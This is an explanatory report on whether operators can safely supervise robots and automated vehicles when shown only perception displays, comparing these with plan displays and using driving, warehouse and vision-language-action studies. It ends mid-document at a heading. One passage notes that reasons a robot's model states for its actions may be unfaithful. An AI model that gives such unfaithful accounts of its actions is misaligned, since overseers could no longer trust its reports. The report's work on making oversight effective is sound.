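# Can operators oversee a robot safely when they are shown only what it sees?

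## What an operator sees and what an operator must decide

Many robots and automated vehicles are supervised through a screen by an operator, the person responsible for the machine. The operator may sit in the driver's seat, stand on the same warehouse floor or work in an office in another city, and has some way to step in when the machine goes wrong. Many of these screens include a perception display, which may show camera video, boxes around objects the software has detected, or an attention map, a heat map over the camera image that marks the regions a model is sensitive to. Few screens show what the machine is about to do, and fewer show why. The question is whether a perception display lets an operator notice a fault and step in before it causes harm, and whether an account of the machine's actions would work better.

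In a hypothetical warehouse, an operator is watching the screen of a robot that is carrying a shelf down an aisle. A worker steps into the aisle some way ahead, and a box labelled "person" appears around him in the right place on the screen. The robot keeps moving. It may be about to brake, it may have a path that passes behind him with a metre to spare, or it may be about to run him over. For the first second or two, the screen looks the same in all three cases, and the operator has to decide whether to stop the robot. Stopping it every time this happened would bring the warehouse to a standstill.

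### From sensing to movement

Conventional robot software is a chain of separate parts. Cameras and laser scanners take raw measurements. A detector turns these into a list of objects, each with a label and a position, and the box on the screen comes from that list. A predictor estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path to the goal that keeps clear of those estimated positions, and a controller converts the path into wheel speeds and braking. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods for explaining robot behaviour, calls the general pattern sense-model-plan-act, because the robot keeps a model of its surroundings and the planner works on that model.

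A correct box therefore shows that the detector worked, but any later part can still fail. In the warehouse, the predictor may wrongly predict that the worker will be back against the shelves by the time the robot arrives. The planner may leave a gap that no person would accept, or the brakes may have failed. In a chain like this, an engineer can at least display the data that passes between two parts. A plan display, which shows what the robot will do next, requires little more than drawing the path the planner has already computed.

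Newer robots may have no such connection to tap. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs robot movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still distinguishes three modules inside it: perception, a "brain" that combines the inputs, and action. But these modules usually exchange only numbers, with no object list or path that a person could read. The network typically cuts the image into patches, converts patches and words into a common format, relates them to one another and produces commands such as joint angles or the velocity of the robot's hand. Some VLAs pick each command from a fixed set of values, much as a language model picks the next word. Others start from random noise and refine it into a smooth movement.

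The policy is the part of a robot's software that turns observations and goals into actions. In the models that Xu and colleagues call pure end-to-end, the policy maps its inputs to low-level actions without explicit reasoning in between, so there may be no separate plan to display. If such a robot's video shows boxes around objects, a separate program may have drawn them, and the policy may never have used them.

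Some designs put a readable step back in. π0.5 writes out a sub-task in words and bases its movements on it, and CoT-VLA generates an image of the next subgoal before it acts. Many VLAs also output a "chunk" of several movements at once, which a developer could draw as a path, though only as far ahead as the chunk reaches. But intermediate steps take computing time, and a moving robot has little to spare. ECoT-Lite, another system in the survey, uses written reasoning during training and skips it when the robot runs. So whether an operator can have a plan display at all may depend on what the developer gave up for speed.

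### Detections, plans and reasons

A screen can show what the robot detects, what it will do, and why. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built displays of the first two for a driving simulator. The perception display drew blue boxes around pedestrians, red ones around vehicles and obstacles, and yellow ones around traffic lights and signs. The plan display drew the car's intended path as a green line reaching three to five seconds ahead, with a shaded area for its braking and steering margin. Sado and colleagues describe WHY-Plan, a method for explaining the choices of robots that navigate among people. When someone asks the robot why it is going this way, it can answer that a somewhat shorter route exists but is more crowded. The method produces this answer by comparing the robot's objective (avoid crowds) with the one the person probably had in mind (take the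 shortest path).

Plan displays and reasons both count as action explanations and are easy to confuse. A plan display shows an operator the robot's planned path but not the reason for it. Suppose the warehouse robot's screen shows a path that curves around the worker. The planner may have curved it to avoid the worker, or because the next shelf is on that side. The operator can let the robot continue in either case, since the worker is safe. But in the second case the robot may drive straight at the next person it meets, and the operator can't tell from the display which case it is. If the path runs through the worker, the operator should stop the robot whatever the reason.

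When the robot's model writes the reason for an action itself (a stated reason), that reason may not be faithful, meaning it may not report what actually determined the action. A path is easier to check because the operator can watch whether the robot follows it.

### Who is supervising, and how long they have

How much this helps depends on who is looking at the screen. A driver supervising a partly automated car has full authority to intervene but almost no time to do so. At Level 2 automation, the car steers and brakes while the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Sometimes the car sounds an alarm to request a takeover, but in a silent failure there is no alarm because the car has not detected its own fault. Wang and colleagues define a silent failure as one in which the system keeps driving although its perception of the road, or its plan, no longer matches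 the road. They note that automation failures can arise in perception, decision-making or control. A missing box on the screen may reveal that the detector has missed a pedestrian, but the boxes will not reveal a planning fault, since they will all be correct if the detector is working.

People do badly even when the automation stops. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, cites a study in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. A silent failure is arguably harder to catch, since the car still appears to be driving itself.

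In remote assistance, by contrast, a distant person sends advice or information to a driverless vehicle, which still drives itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes helpers who see live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and who can rewind the video. This perception display comes with a question, such as which lane is closed by an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and none watches a vehicle continuously.

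Companies' replies to a 2026 inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey show that they give these helpers different powers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks, and that a truck that gets no answer should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. According to Waymo's reply, advice takes seconds to arrive, the car may reject it, and it is not meant for avoiding collisions. Motional's reply describes what amounts to a plan display, in which the car comes to a safe stop and sends the helper its situation and a proposed plan, which the helper can approve or replace. Tesla gives helpers the most control, and its reply states that they can drive the car directly as a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and never exceeding 10 mph.

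The engineer Philip Koopman questions the line between advising and driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he points out that a vehicle can be "in charge" of the driving while a remote human still performs some of it. In either role, a helper who waits for requests is poorly placed to catch a fault that the car does not detect, because the car has no reason to ask for help.

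A technician arrives after the robot has stopped, and may have minutes or hours to decide what to do. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) covers cases where an error halts the robot in the middle of a task and the first person on the scene is a warehouse worker, a laboratory technician or a homeowner with no training in robotics. That person has to find the cause and choose a remedy. The explanations that helped most gave both the robot's recent actions and some context about its surroundings. In an earlier experiment with a robot that picks up and places objects, reported in *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), people chose better remedies when the explanation included that context than when it covered only the action or when they had no explanation. The technician needs to know why the robot stopped, and its intended path is of little use for that.

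### Knowing the scene and knowing the machine

Researchers use the term situation awareness for what a supervisor has to keep in mind. Endsley's standard 1995 definition, as set out in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024), has three levels: perception of what is present, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will happen next. The warehouse operator sees a worker in the aisle, understands that the worker has his back to the robot, and predicts that he will still be there in three seconds.

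The operator needs the same kind of knowledge about the robot as about the scene. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) applies the levels to the AI system itself: what it decided, why it decided that, and what it will decide the next time it is in a similar state. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) puts the state of the world at the first level, the agent's current decision-making at the second and its future behaviour at the third.

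Researchers disagree on where a plan display belongs in this scheme. Wang and colleagues link it to projection, the highest level. The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Sado and colleagues describe, puts the robot's goal and intended action at the first stage, its reasoning at the second, and its expected outcomes, with their uncertainty and chance of failure, at the third. So a claim that a display "supports projection" is hard to interpret without knowing which scheme its author used. It seems safer to ask separately what the operator knows about the scene and about the machine. A driver can often see the pedestrian through the windscreen anyway. The box usefully shows that the software has detected him, but it doesn't show whether the car will stop.

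### What would make a display adequate

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, from error detection, in which the person must recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Error detection is more demanding, and silent failures require it.

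Serious accidents are too rare to count in most experiments, so researchers have to measure how well operators perform. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which cues have to be available and the person has to notice them and interpret them correctly. This suggests measuring both the share of faults that operators notice and the number of false alarms. If a robot meets people a thousand times and is at fault in ten of those meetings, an operator who stops it every time catches all ten faults but also makes 990 needless stops. A display is better only if it helps operators distinguish the ten meetings where the robot is at fault from the rest.

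The operator also has limited time to act. Suppose the warehouse robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, the worker is 6 metres away, and the robot needs one second of steady braking to stop. It covers 0.75 metres while braking, so braking must begin within 3.5 seconds. An operator who spends two seconds working out that the robot is not slowing down, and one more reaching for the button, has half a second to spare. A plan display that showed the straight path at once could in principle save most of those two seconds.

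The remaining measure is whether the operator intervened correctly. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that operators can make poor decisions even when their situation awareness is excellent. Experiments do not always capture such mistakes. Wang and colleagues registered a takeover when a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10% of its travel. They recorded how early the takeover came and classed it as an error if it fell outside a window of about ten seconds before the collision. After a takeover inside the window, the simulator skipped the rest of the event as though the driver had avoided the hazard. The experiment therefore measured only whether drivers acted in time, and a driver who swerved the wrong way would have scored the same as one who braked.

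Even with a better display, the operator needs the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment. Gaube and colleagues caution that explanations do not guarantee reliable intervention.

Many studies of explanations ask people how much they trust the system or how satisfied they are with it. These scores do not measure whether an explanation is adequate, partly because the right amount of trust depends on whether the robot is working properly. High trust prevents needless stops when the robot is working, but it delays a necessary stop when the robot is faulty.

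Ratings can also be misleading. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked participants to decide whether fat made up more than a given share of a plate of food, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar. The other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, which is closer to a perception display. People caught the AI's errors better with the similar plates, yet they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. The preference reversed when the task was to predict the AI's answer rather than to make the decision, so testing how well people predict a machine cannot safely replace testing how well they supervise it. Judging food is very different from supervising a robot, but a similar gap appears in the simulator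 study by Wang and colleagues, where showing the car's intended path raised drivers' trust while the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over successfully.

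## Theoretical arguments: what a perception display leaves out

### Same boxes, different actions

What a robot does next depends on more than what it perceives. In symbols,

*a* = π(*p*, *g*, *c*)

where *a* is the action, *p* is what the robot perceives, *g* is its goal, and *c* is the context, meaning anything else that bears on the choice, such as a speed limit in one part of the warehouse. The policy, π, turns these into an action. A perception display carries information about *p* only, so two robots with different policies can have identical screens and act differently. The display underdetermines the action, in the sense that more than one action is consistent with it.

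Suppose two warehouse robots each detect a person 2 metres ahead. One stops whenever a person is within 3 metres and the other only when a person is within 1 metre, so the first stops and the second drives on. Both screens correctly show a box labelled "person, 2 m", so an operator can't tell from them which robot will stop. The same problem arises when two robots have the same policy but different goals. A robot whose next shelf is on the left turns away from the person, while one bound for the end of the aisle keeps driving towards them.

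Driving on at 2 metres may be safe at low speed, but a third robot that had lost its stopping rule in a software update would also drive on. If it and the 1-metre robot both move at 1 metre per second towards a person who is standing still, they behave identically for the first second after reaching 2 metres. Then the 1-metre robot stops, and the other robot's operator has one second to notice that it hasn't stopped before it hits the person. A display of each robot's plan could have distinguished them at 2 metres, because one path would end short of the person and the other would run through him.

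Most policy failures may also happen when the boxes are correct. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models automated driving mathematically. In two of its settings, the driving policy fails at a rate of one in a thousand when perception has failed, and one in 100,000 or one in a million after a correct and timely detection. A policy failure after a correct detection is still more likely overall than a failure of both, because perception seldom fails in the model. The paper assumes these numbers rather than measuring them. At the same policy failure rates, double failures would become more common if perception failed in more than about 1% or 0.1% of hazards, respectively.

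*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2026) reports a real case. The researchers drove a self-driving car towards a cyclist on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel, and the car stopped safely every time. Later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not set up the planner to take cyclists as input. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system had braked, so even the car's outward behaviour gave no sign of the fault.

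The driver did get a hint from a layer of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", which Kenny and colleagues had added just before the step at which the planner scores its candidate paths. The dashboard showed the concept readings as percentages. The cyclist reading stayed below 1%, and over time the driver began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. The dashboard also showed the chosen path, but the researchers credit the concept reading for the driver's caution. The warning was correct in this case but crude, since the concept layer was close to useless at recognising cyclists in held-out data too.

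### What a skilled viewer can predict

An operator who already knows the robot's policy, its goal and the context can work out its action from the boxes on the screen, so the display does not always leave the action underdetermined. The operator's prior knowledge therefore matters, and the best-known attempt to include it in a theory of explanation starts from situation awareness.

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, sort explanations by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 (perception) covers what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs. Level 2 (comprehension) covers why, including its goals. Level 3 (projection) covers what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for it to act differently.

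A designer using the framework starts with the person's task, lists the decisions it involves, and works out what each decision requires at each level. Sanneman and Shah's example is a rover on another planet. An engineer monitoring the rover's health needs to know its battery charge and planned path (level 1), the power each activity uses (level 2), and the charge that would remain afterwards (level 3). A scientist on the same mission needs to know how the rover classified a rock and whether different lighting would change the answer. Researchers test the result by freezing a simulation at random moments and asking people what is happening.

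Perception displays, stated reasons and plan displays do not correspond one-to-one to levels 1, 2 and 3, even in Sanneman and Shah's own placements. They put attention maps at level 2 because such maps are meant to show which inputs mattered. They put a plan at level 1 when a planning program simply outputs it, and at level 3 when a robot is carrying it out. Other researchers define the levels differently. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) uses level 2 for how the car understands the objects around it and their actions, and level 3 for what both the car and other road users may do next.

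*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* adapts the framework to self-driving cars and defines an explanation by four elements: the traffic scene, the chosen action, the factor that caused it and when the explanation is given. The paper suggests that levels 1 and 2 matter more to users than level 3, since users care most about the current scene. That may be right for passengers, but it seems wrong for an operator who has to stop a robot before it hits someone, and who needs to know its next action more than the cause of its current one.

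*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* tested how explanations affect each level of situation awareness. All 48 participants watched first-person video of both players as a software agent helped a human build a house in the video game Minecraft, and they answered questions every two minutes. Adding explanations made no significant difference to perception, apparently because the video was enough. A short phrase giving the agent's status improved comprehension. Only a decision tree, which showed the agent's rules and highlighted the branch in use, significantly improved how well people could project what the agent would do.

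This fits the formula above, and it fits the framework fairly well. The video gave people *p*, and the tree gave them π. None of the displays showed the agent's future path. People predicted better with the tree because they could see the rule and apply it themselves.

The levels are less separate in the results of Kenny and colleagues. They showed replays of real driving to 100 people online. When the car did something surprising, people who saw the concept readings answered better at all three levels. Although the readings were meant to explain why the car acted, they most improved perception, people's knowledge of what the car was taking in, by about 1.3 standard deviations. The gain was smallest for projection, at about 0.6.

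A perception display can therefore support projection if the viewer already knows how the robot responds to what it sees. An operator who has worked with the 3-metre robot for a month sees "person, 2 m" and expects it to stop. But this operator has only learned how a working robot behaves. After the update that removes the stopping rule, they will see the same box and still expect a stop, probably with more confidence than a novice would. The driver who approached the cyclist had similar grounds for confidence, because every earlier run had ended in a safe stop. Skill therefore helps much less with faults in the policy than with faults in *p*, where an experienced viewer can tell at once what will follow from a missing box.

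### Where each kind of fault would show

Comparing displays requires knowing what can go wrong. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) sorts the faults of automated driving systems into localisation (the vehicle's estimate of where it is), perception, prediction, planning, control and general system faults. The table below uses a similar list but adds wrong goals, because a robot may choose among several tasks.

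| Fault | In the warehouse | Content that could reveal it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The detector has no entry for the worker | Boxes over live video; a path that runs through him | As soon as he is in view; with a path alone, once the path reaches him |
| Wrong prediction | The software expects him to step aside | His predicted movement; a path through the spot where he stands | As soon as the prediction or path appears; with boxes alone, once he fails to move |
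| Wrong goal | The robot is heading for the wrong shelf | The goal, in words or on a map | Before it sets off; with a short path, only where the two routes part |
| Bad plan | The path passes 10 centimetres from him | The path, with its planned speed | As soon as the planner chooses it, often a few seconds ahead |
| Control fault | The brakes do not respond | Planned and actual movement side by side; a brake test | Once the robot departs from its plan; with a test, before it moves |

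Boxes give early warning in the first row only. In the other rows, an operator who sees only boxes has to wait for the robot to do something odd. Showing the planned path gives early warning in more rows, including for many missed objects, because a path through a worker is wrong whether the detector missed him or the planner failed to account for him. The operator must still be able to see the worker, on video or directly, to know that the path is wrong. The display must also show speeds along the path, because a plain line through the worker looks the same whether or not the plan includes braking.

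With a VLA that goes straight from images to movements, some of this content may not exist.

### Boxes, plans or automatic checks

There is a good case that perception displays are enough. If the detector misses a person, the planner has nothing to steer around, and no check that relies on the same list of objects will find the mistake. An operator can find it by seeing a person on the video with no box around them. Software can catch a bad plan, because the robot already has both the path and the list of objects, so a fairly simple program can test whether they collide and then brake. On this view, operators should look for the faults that can only be found by checking the scene independently, and software should handle the rest.

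The case for showing only what the robot sees is even stronger when a vehicle has stopped and sends a narrow question, such as a Waymo car's query about which lane the cones have closed. The helper can find the answer in the scene and has time to look. Showing more could even do harm. Sanneman and Shah warn that excessive or irrelevant information can confuse people and add to their workload. In a second Minecraft experiment in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, the more skilled players took longer to finish the house when they had explanations. The researchers suspect that these players could already anticipate the agent, so reading the explanations only slowed them down.

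Those who want action explanations reply that an operator supervising a moving robot has to judge its actions. With only bounding boxes to look at, the operator has to work out mentally what the robot will do, which takes time and fails when the operator is wrong about its policy. The automatic collision test does not remove the problem, because it catches plans that hit things but misses collision-free plans that are foolish or serve the wrong goal.

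Goals are a particular worry with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that such an agent may pick its own sub-goals or switch between objectives, so the people around it will not automatically know what it is pursuing. They call explanations of how an input led to an output "zero-order", and those that give the agent's current goal or objective "first-order". They argue that most research on explainable AI has focused on zero-order explanations.

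Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, also wants an AI system to show its goals and projected actions, as well as what it perceives and how well it can handle the situations ahead, but adds that people making decisions in real time often can't stop to read complex explanations. The argument for action explanations is therefore much stronger for a path or a goal that an operator can take in at a glance than for a paragraph of reasons, which might also misstate why the system chose the action.

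Endsley gives reason to doubt an assumption both sides make, that the operator is watching the display. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. A person who watches a robot work correctly for weeks will start to attend to other things and miss the rare fault, however plainly the screen shows it. Endsley accepts that transparent displays help, citing two large meta-analyses, but holds that they do not solve this problem. Endsley also reports that, across 37 studies, people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it, so an operator who has lost track may not realise that he should look harder.

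On this argument, the robot needs automatic checks that alert the operator when something is wrong. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, built such checks for a simulated robot that arranges nine blocks on a table. The designers list the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making, such as that it can grip the blocks, and write a small program to check each one while the robot works. A statistical model trained on earlier runs uses the results to estimate the probability of success. In one run, the robot reported a probability of about 5%, which it said would be 75% if one violated assumption, "setup grippable", were met. Shortly afterwards it was met, and the estimate rose to about 75%.

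Such a report could alert the operator to a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. The evidence is thin, however. The model separated successes from failures quite well, but the test set held only 19 runs, and the researchers judged the explanations themselves without a user study. The method is also limited in principle, because the checkers cover only the assumptions that a designer thought to list, and a checker that relies on the robot's own cameras may miss the same worker that the detector misses. Someone must still watch for the faults that the checkers don't catch. If the checks are good, those faults will be rarer, and by Endsley's conundrum the operator will be even less ready for them.

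### How the mix of faults changes the answer

Much of the disagreement over whether to show operators a robot's perception or its plan depends on which faults the robot has, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a perception display reveals to an attentive operator 70% of perception faults and 10% of later faults (those in prediction, goals, planning and control). A plan display reveals 60% of both kinds. Out of 100 faults, 60 are in perception.

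- The perception display reveals 42 perception faults and 4 later ones, or 46 in all.
- The plan display reveals 36 perception faults and 24 later ones, or 60 in all.

The plan display wins here although most of the faults are in perception and the perception display is better at revealing those. To find where the two tie, let *x* be the share of faults that are in perception:

0.7*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.6

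This gives *x* = 5/6, or about 83%. The perception display has a 10-percentage-point advantage on perception faults, and the plan display has a 50-point advantage on later faults, so perception faults must be five times as common as later ones for the two displays to reveal equally many faults. This break-even point depends heavily on the guesses. If the perception display revealed 90% of perception faults, the break-even point would fall to 62.5%.

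An operator could have both displays. With the original numbers, they would together reveal between 66 and 88 faults in 100, depending on how much they overlapped, provided that the extra content did not distract him. Attention is the larger problem. If the operator is looking at the right moment only one time in five, the totals of 46 and 60 fall to about 9 and 12. The plan display still reveals more, and the two displays still tie at 83%, but choosing the better one now gains about 3 faults in 100 instead of 14. An automatic check that caught 30 faults in 100 by itself would catch more than the operator would with either display.

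Whether boxes are enough therefore depends on the mix of faults and on whether anyone is watching. Perception faults appear to make up well under five in six of all faults, at least in the available records for test cars. Companies that test automated cars report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves automated mode because of a failure or because the test driver takes control. The Robot Report listed the causes of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017. Sixteen, or about a quarter, were perception discrepancies, 19 were unwanted manoeuvres and 5 were wrong predictions of what other road users would do. Hardware and software faults made up most of the rest.

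Later records support the same conclusion. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used machine learning to group the disengagement reports for 2023. The largest group held 3,566 reports, more than half of the total, and in 1,926 of these a wrong prediction had led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Wrong predictions alone therefore make up at least 27% of all reports, which leaves at most 73% for perception. At the invented detection rates, that would favour the plan display.

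These records are a rough guide at best. A wrong prediction can start with a poor detection, so some of those 1,926 cases may be perception faults. Test drivers started 86% of disengagements on average in 2022 and 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, sometimes only out of caution. A fault that neither driver nor car noticed would leave no report at all, and only 4% of the reports gave a distinct description of what happened. The mix of faults could be quite different for warehouse robots and VLAs, and an operator's employer would have to count the faults of its own machines to know which kind is more common.

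## Tests of robot models: does an attention map show what drives the action?

An attention map comes from the policy itself, unlike the boxes on an operator's screen, and researchers can compute one even for a VLA that has no object list or planned path to display. If the map highlights a worker in the aisle, an operator may naturally conclude that the robot is taking him into account. Researchers can test that conclusion without operators by changing the scene or the network and checking whether the map and the movement change together.

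### Reading the weights

Most VLAs are transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Each patch of the camera image becomes a token, which is a list of numbers. Each word in the instruction becomes one or more tokens, and further tokens represent the movements the network will compute. In every layer, the network updates each token with information from the others. It scores how relevant each other token is, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and mixes in the other tokens' contents in those proportions.

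To draw an attention map, a researcher picks a token, collects the weights it gives to the image patches, usually averages them over several layers, and colours the patches by weight. A map drawn from the word "bottle" shows where the network connects that word to the image (name attention), while one drawn from the movement tokens shows which patches feed directly into the action (action attention). These maps can look quite different, and an operator who saw a heat map labelled "attention" would not know which kind it was.

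*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) mapped the action attention of two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA, on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. The maps look sensible. When the arm had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed. The brightest patch fell on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time for OpenVLA and 63% of the time for π0.5. Yet π0.5 completed 93.5% of its attempts and OpenVLA only 58%. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but attention can evidently fall on the right things while the policy performs badly. When the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, the arm often carried on with the original task.

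There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that an attention map shows what drives the action. An attention weight measures how much information a token takes from an image patch, but later layers may discard that information. Other information can affect the robot's movement without passing through the image patches, and a map of the patches won't show it.

### Blurring the image

The other way to make a map is to change the image and measure how much the output changes. The researcher blurs or masks one region, runs the policy again, and repeats this for every region. In the notation used earlier for the policy, with *p* now standing for the camera image:

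*m*(*S*) = | π(*p*₋ₛ, *g*, *c*) − π(*p*, *g*, *c*) |

Here *p*₋ₛ is the same image with region *S* blurred, and the goal *g* and context *c* stay fixed. The bars mean the size of the difference between the two actions, and regions with a large *m* appear bright.

Suppose the warehouse robot slows to 0.2 metres per second when a worker is in view, but would drive at 1.5 if he were blurred out of the image. His region scores 1.3, the difference between the two speeds. Blurring a label on a shelf doesn't change the speed, so the label scores 0. If a fault in the policy made the robot drive at 1.5 whether or not the worker was there, his region would also score 0. The map would be dark where he stands, which would be a valuable warning. Attention weights might not give that warning, because they could be large on the worker in both cases.

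The method has its own problems, which researchers noticed before VLAs existed. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) studied software agents that learn to play Atari games. It points out that the game could never produce a blurred patch, so the network may respond to the blur in ways that have little to do with the missing content.

Atrey and colleagues' best-known example is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A good strategy is to open a tunnel through the bricks so the ball gets behind them. Maps made by blurring were bright over the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should be just as bright over a tunnel in another position. The researchers mirrored the brick pattern from left to right, and in a second test also mirrored the ball and paddle. The bright area did not follow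 the tunnel in either test.

Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour for which other researchers had used such maps as evidence. Only three had any further experimental support. They think maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which someone must then test by changing the state of the game. An engineer can run such tests, but an operator who has two seconds to decide whether to stop a robot doesn't have time.

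### When the map is right and the arm is wrong

In November 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on six VLAs in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They used LIBERO tasks in which the arm picks up a named grocery item and puts it in a basket. In the training demonstrations for each task, the requested item is always in the same place, so a policy can succeed in training either by finding the item in the image or by going to the place associated with its name.

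To separate these, the researchers swapped the positions of the requested item and another item, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models closed it at the requested item's original position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the requested item. π0.5 closed it at the original position in 121 of 200 episodes and on the requested item in 42.

In a second test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction requested a different item in it. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA still went to the location of the scene's usual target in every episode, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200, which suggests the instruction had little effect on them. The instruction did change where π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 went, but they mostly went to where the requested item had been in training instead of where it was now.

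After the researchers moved an object, π0.5's arm usually went elsewhere, but its name attention suggests that the network had still connected the object's name to its new position. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of name attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Over nine objects, the patches covering a moved object received 6.4 times the image average when the instruction named that object, and 1.3 times when it named something else.

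An operator who expected the arm to go to the object such a map highlights would usually have been wrong in these tests. In four of the five swap tasks, which account for 160 of the 200 episodes, the name attention of π0.5 reliably picked out the requested item. Even if all 42 successful reaches came from those four tasks, the arm would still have missed the item in 118 of the 160 episodes, or 74%.

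#### Cutting the two pathways

One possible explanation is that the network locates the object and then makes no use of the information. To find out, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network while leaving the image and the instruction unchanged. The instruction can influence the movement by two pathways:

- On the grounding pathway, the image tokens take in the instruction, which makes the tokens of the named object stand out, and the movement tokens then take in the image.
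- On the direct pathway, the movement tokens take in the instruction without going through the image tokens.

Cutting a pathway means setting the attention weights along it to zero in every layer. If π0.5 made no use of the object's location, cutting the grounding pathway should leave the number of successful reaches unchanged. The results were very different for the two cuts:

| Pathway cut | Closed on the moved object (of 200) | Closed at the old place (of 200) | Action attention on the moved object (median, no cut = 1) |
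|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 1 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 0.54 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 1.04 |

The count starts at 29 instead of 42 because the researchers applied a stricter rule here. In two tasks, the swap had put the requested item where another item had stood in training. A reach there might have been luck, so they excluded those reaches.

π0.5's reaches evidently depended on the grounding pathway, since there were none without it. The direct pathway pulled the arm back to the old place, and removing it more than doubled the number of reaches. Results were similar in a repeat with 250 episodes per cut, where reaches fell from 35 to 0 without the grounding pathway and rose from 35 to 71 without the direct pathway.

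The researchers also checked what the direct pathway carries by feeding it the instruction for a different object while the image tokens kept the original instruction. On the orange juice task, the gripper went to the other object's training location in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the direct pathway carried the original instruction or no instruction.

The last column of the table matters most for displays. With the direct pathway cut, the arm behaved very differently, but its action attention on the moved object rose by only 4%. Someone comparing the two maps would have trouble telling them apart. The map does have some relation to the movement, because action attention fell by almost half when the grounding pathway was removed. But a map drawn over the image could show only one of the movement's two causes. The other, the direct pathway from the instruction to the arm, had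 almost no effect on the map.

This fault is also hard to detect in ordinary use. In the original scenes, with every item in its usual place, π0.5 still reached the right item in 249 of 250 episodes without the direct pathway and in 213 of 250 without the grounding pathway. Both pathways lead to the same spot in these scenes, so success can't show which one the robot depends on. A warehouse that tested its robots only on familiar shelf layouts would have the same problem.

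Zhang and colleagues then used this diagnosis to correct the model's behavior. At each step in generating a movement, their method measures how much each pathway contributes, strengthens the grounding pathway and subtracts the direct one. Over 500 episodes with swapped items, successful reaches rose from 22% to 53% without retraining. For the milk, they rose from 0 of 50 to 46 of 50. These gains support their account of the cause, since amplifying a signal unrelated to the movement would be unlikely to produce them.

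#### A worse policy with a more honest map

π0, an earlier model in the same family, fails in nearly the same way. It closed the gripper at the old place in 197 of 200 swap episodes. But its name attention stayed close to the image average wherever the object was, and by the strict count neither cut produced any reaches to the moved object in the main test. From the arm's behaviour alone, nobody could tell that π0 had failed to locate the object while π0.5 had located it and gone elsewhere.

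π0.5 is a considerably better policy than π0, but its attention map is more misleading. The map is sharp and centred on the correct item, which would probably reassure an operator, whereas π0's diffuse map might make the operator wary.

A plan display would have shown an operator that the arm was heading for the wrong item, whichever pathway had caused the error, but perhaps only once the arm was well on its way. In these tests, π0.5 computed ten movements at a time and carried out only five before computing again, in episodes of up to 220 steps. The drawn path would therefore have been short, and at first it might not have pointed clearly at either item.

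### When the map is wrong too

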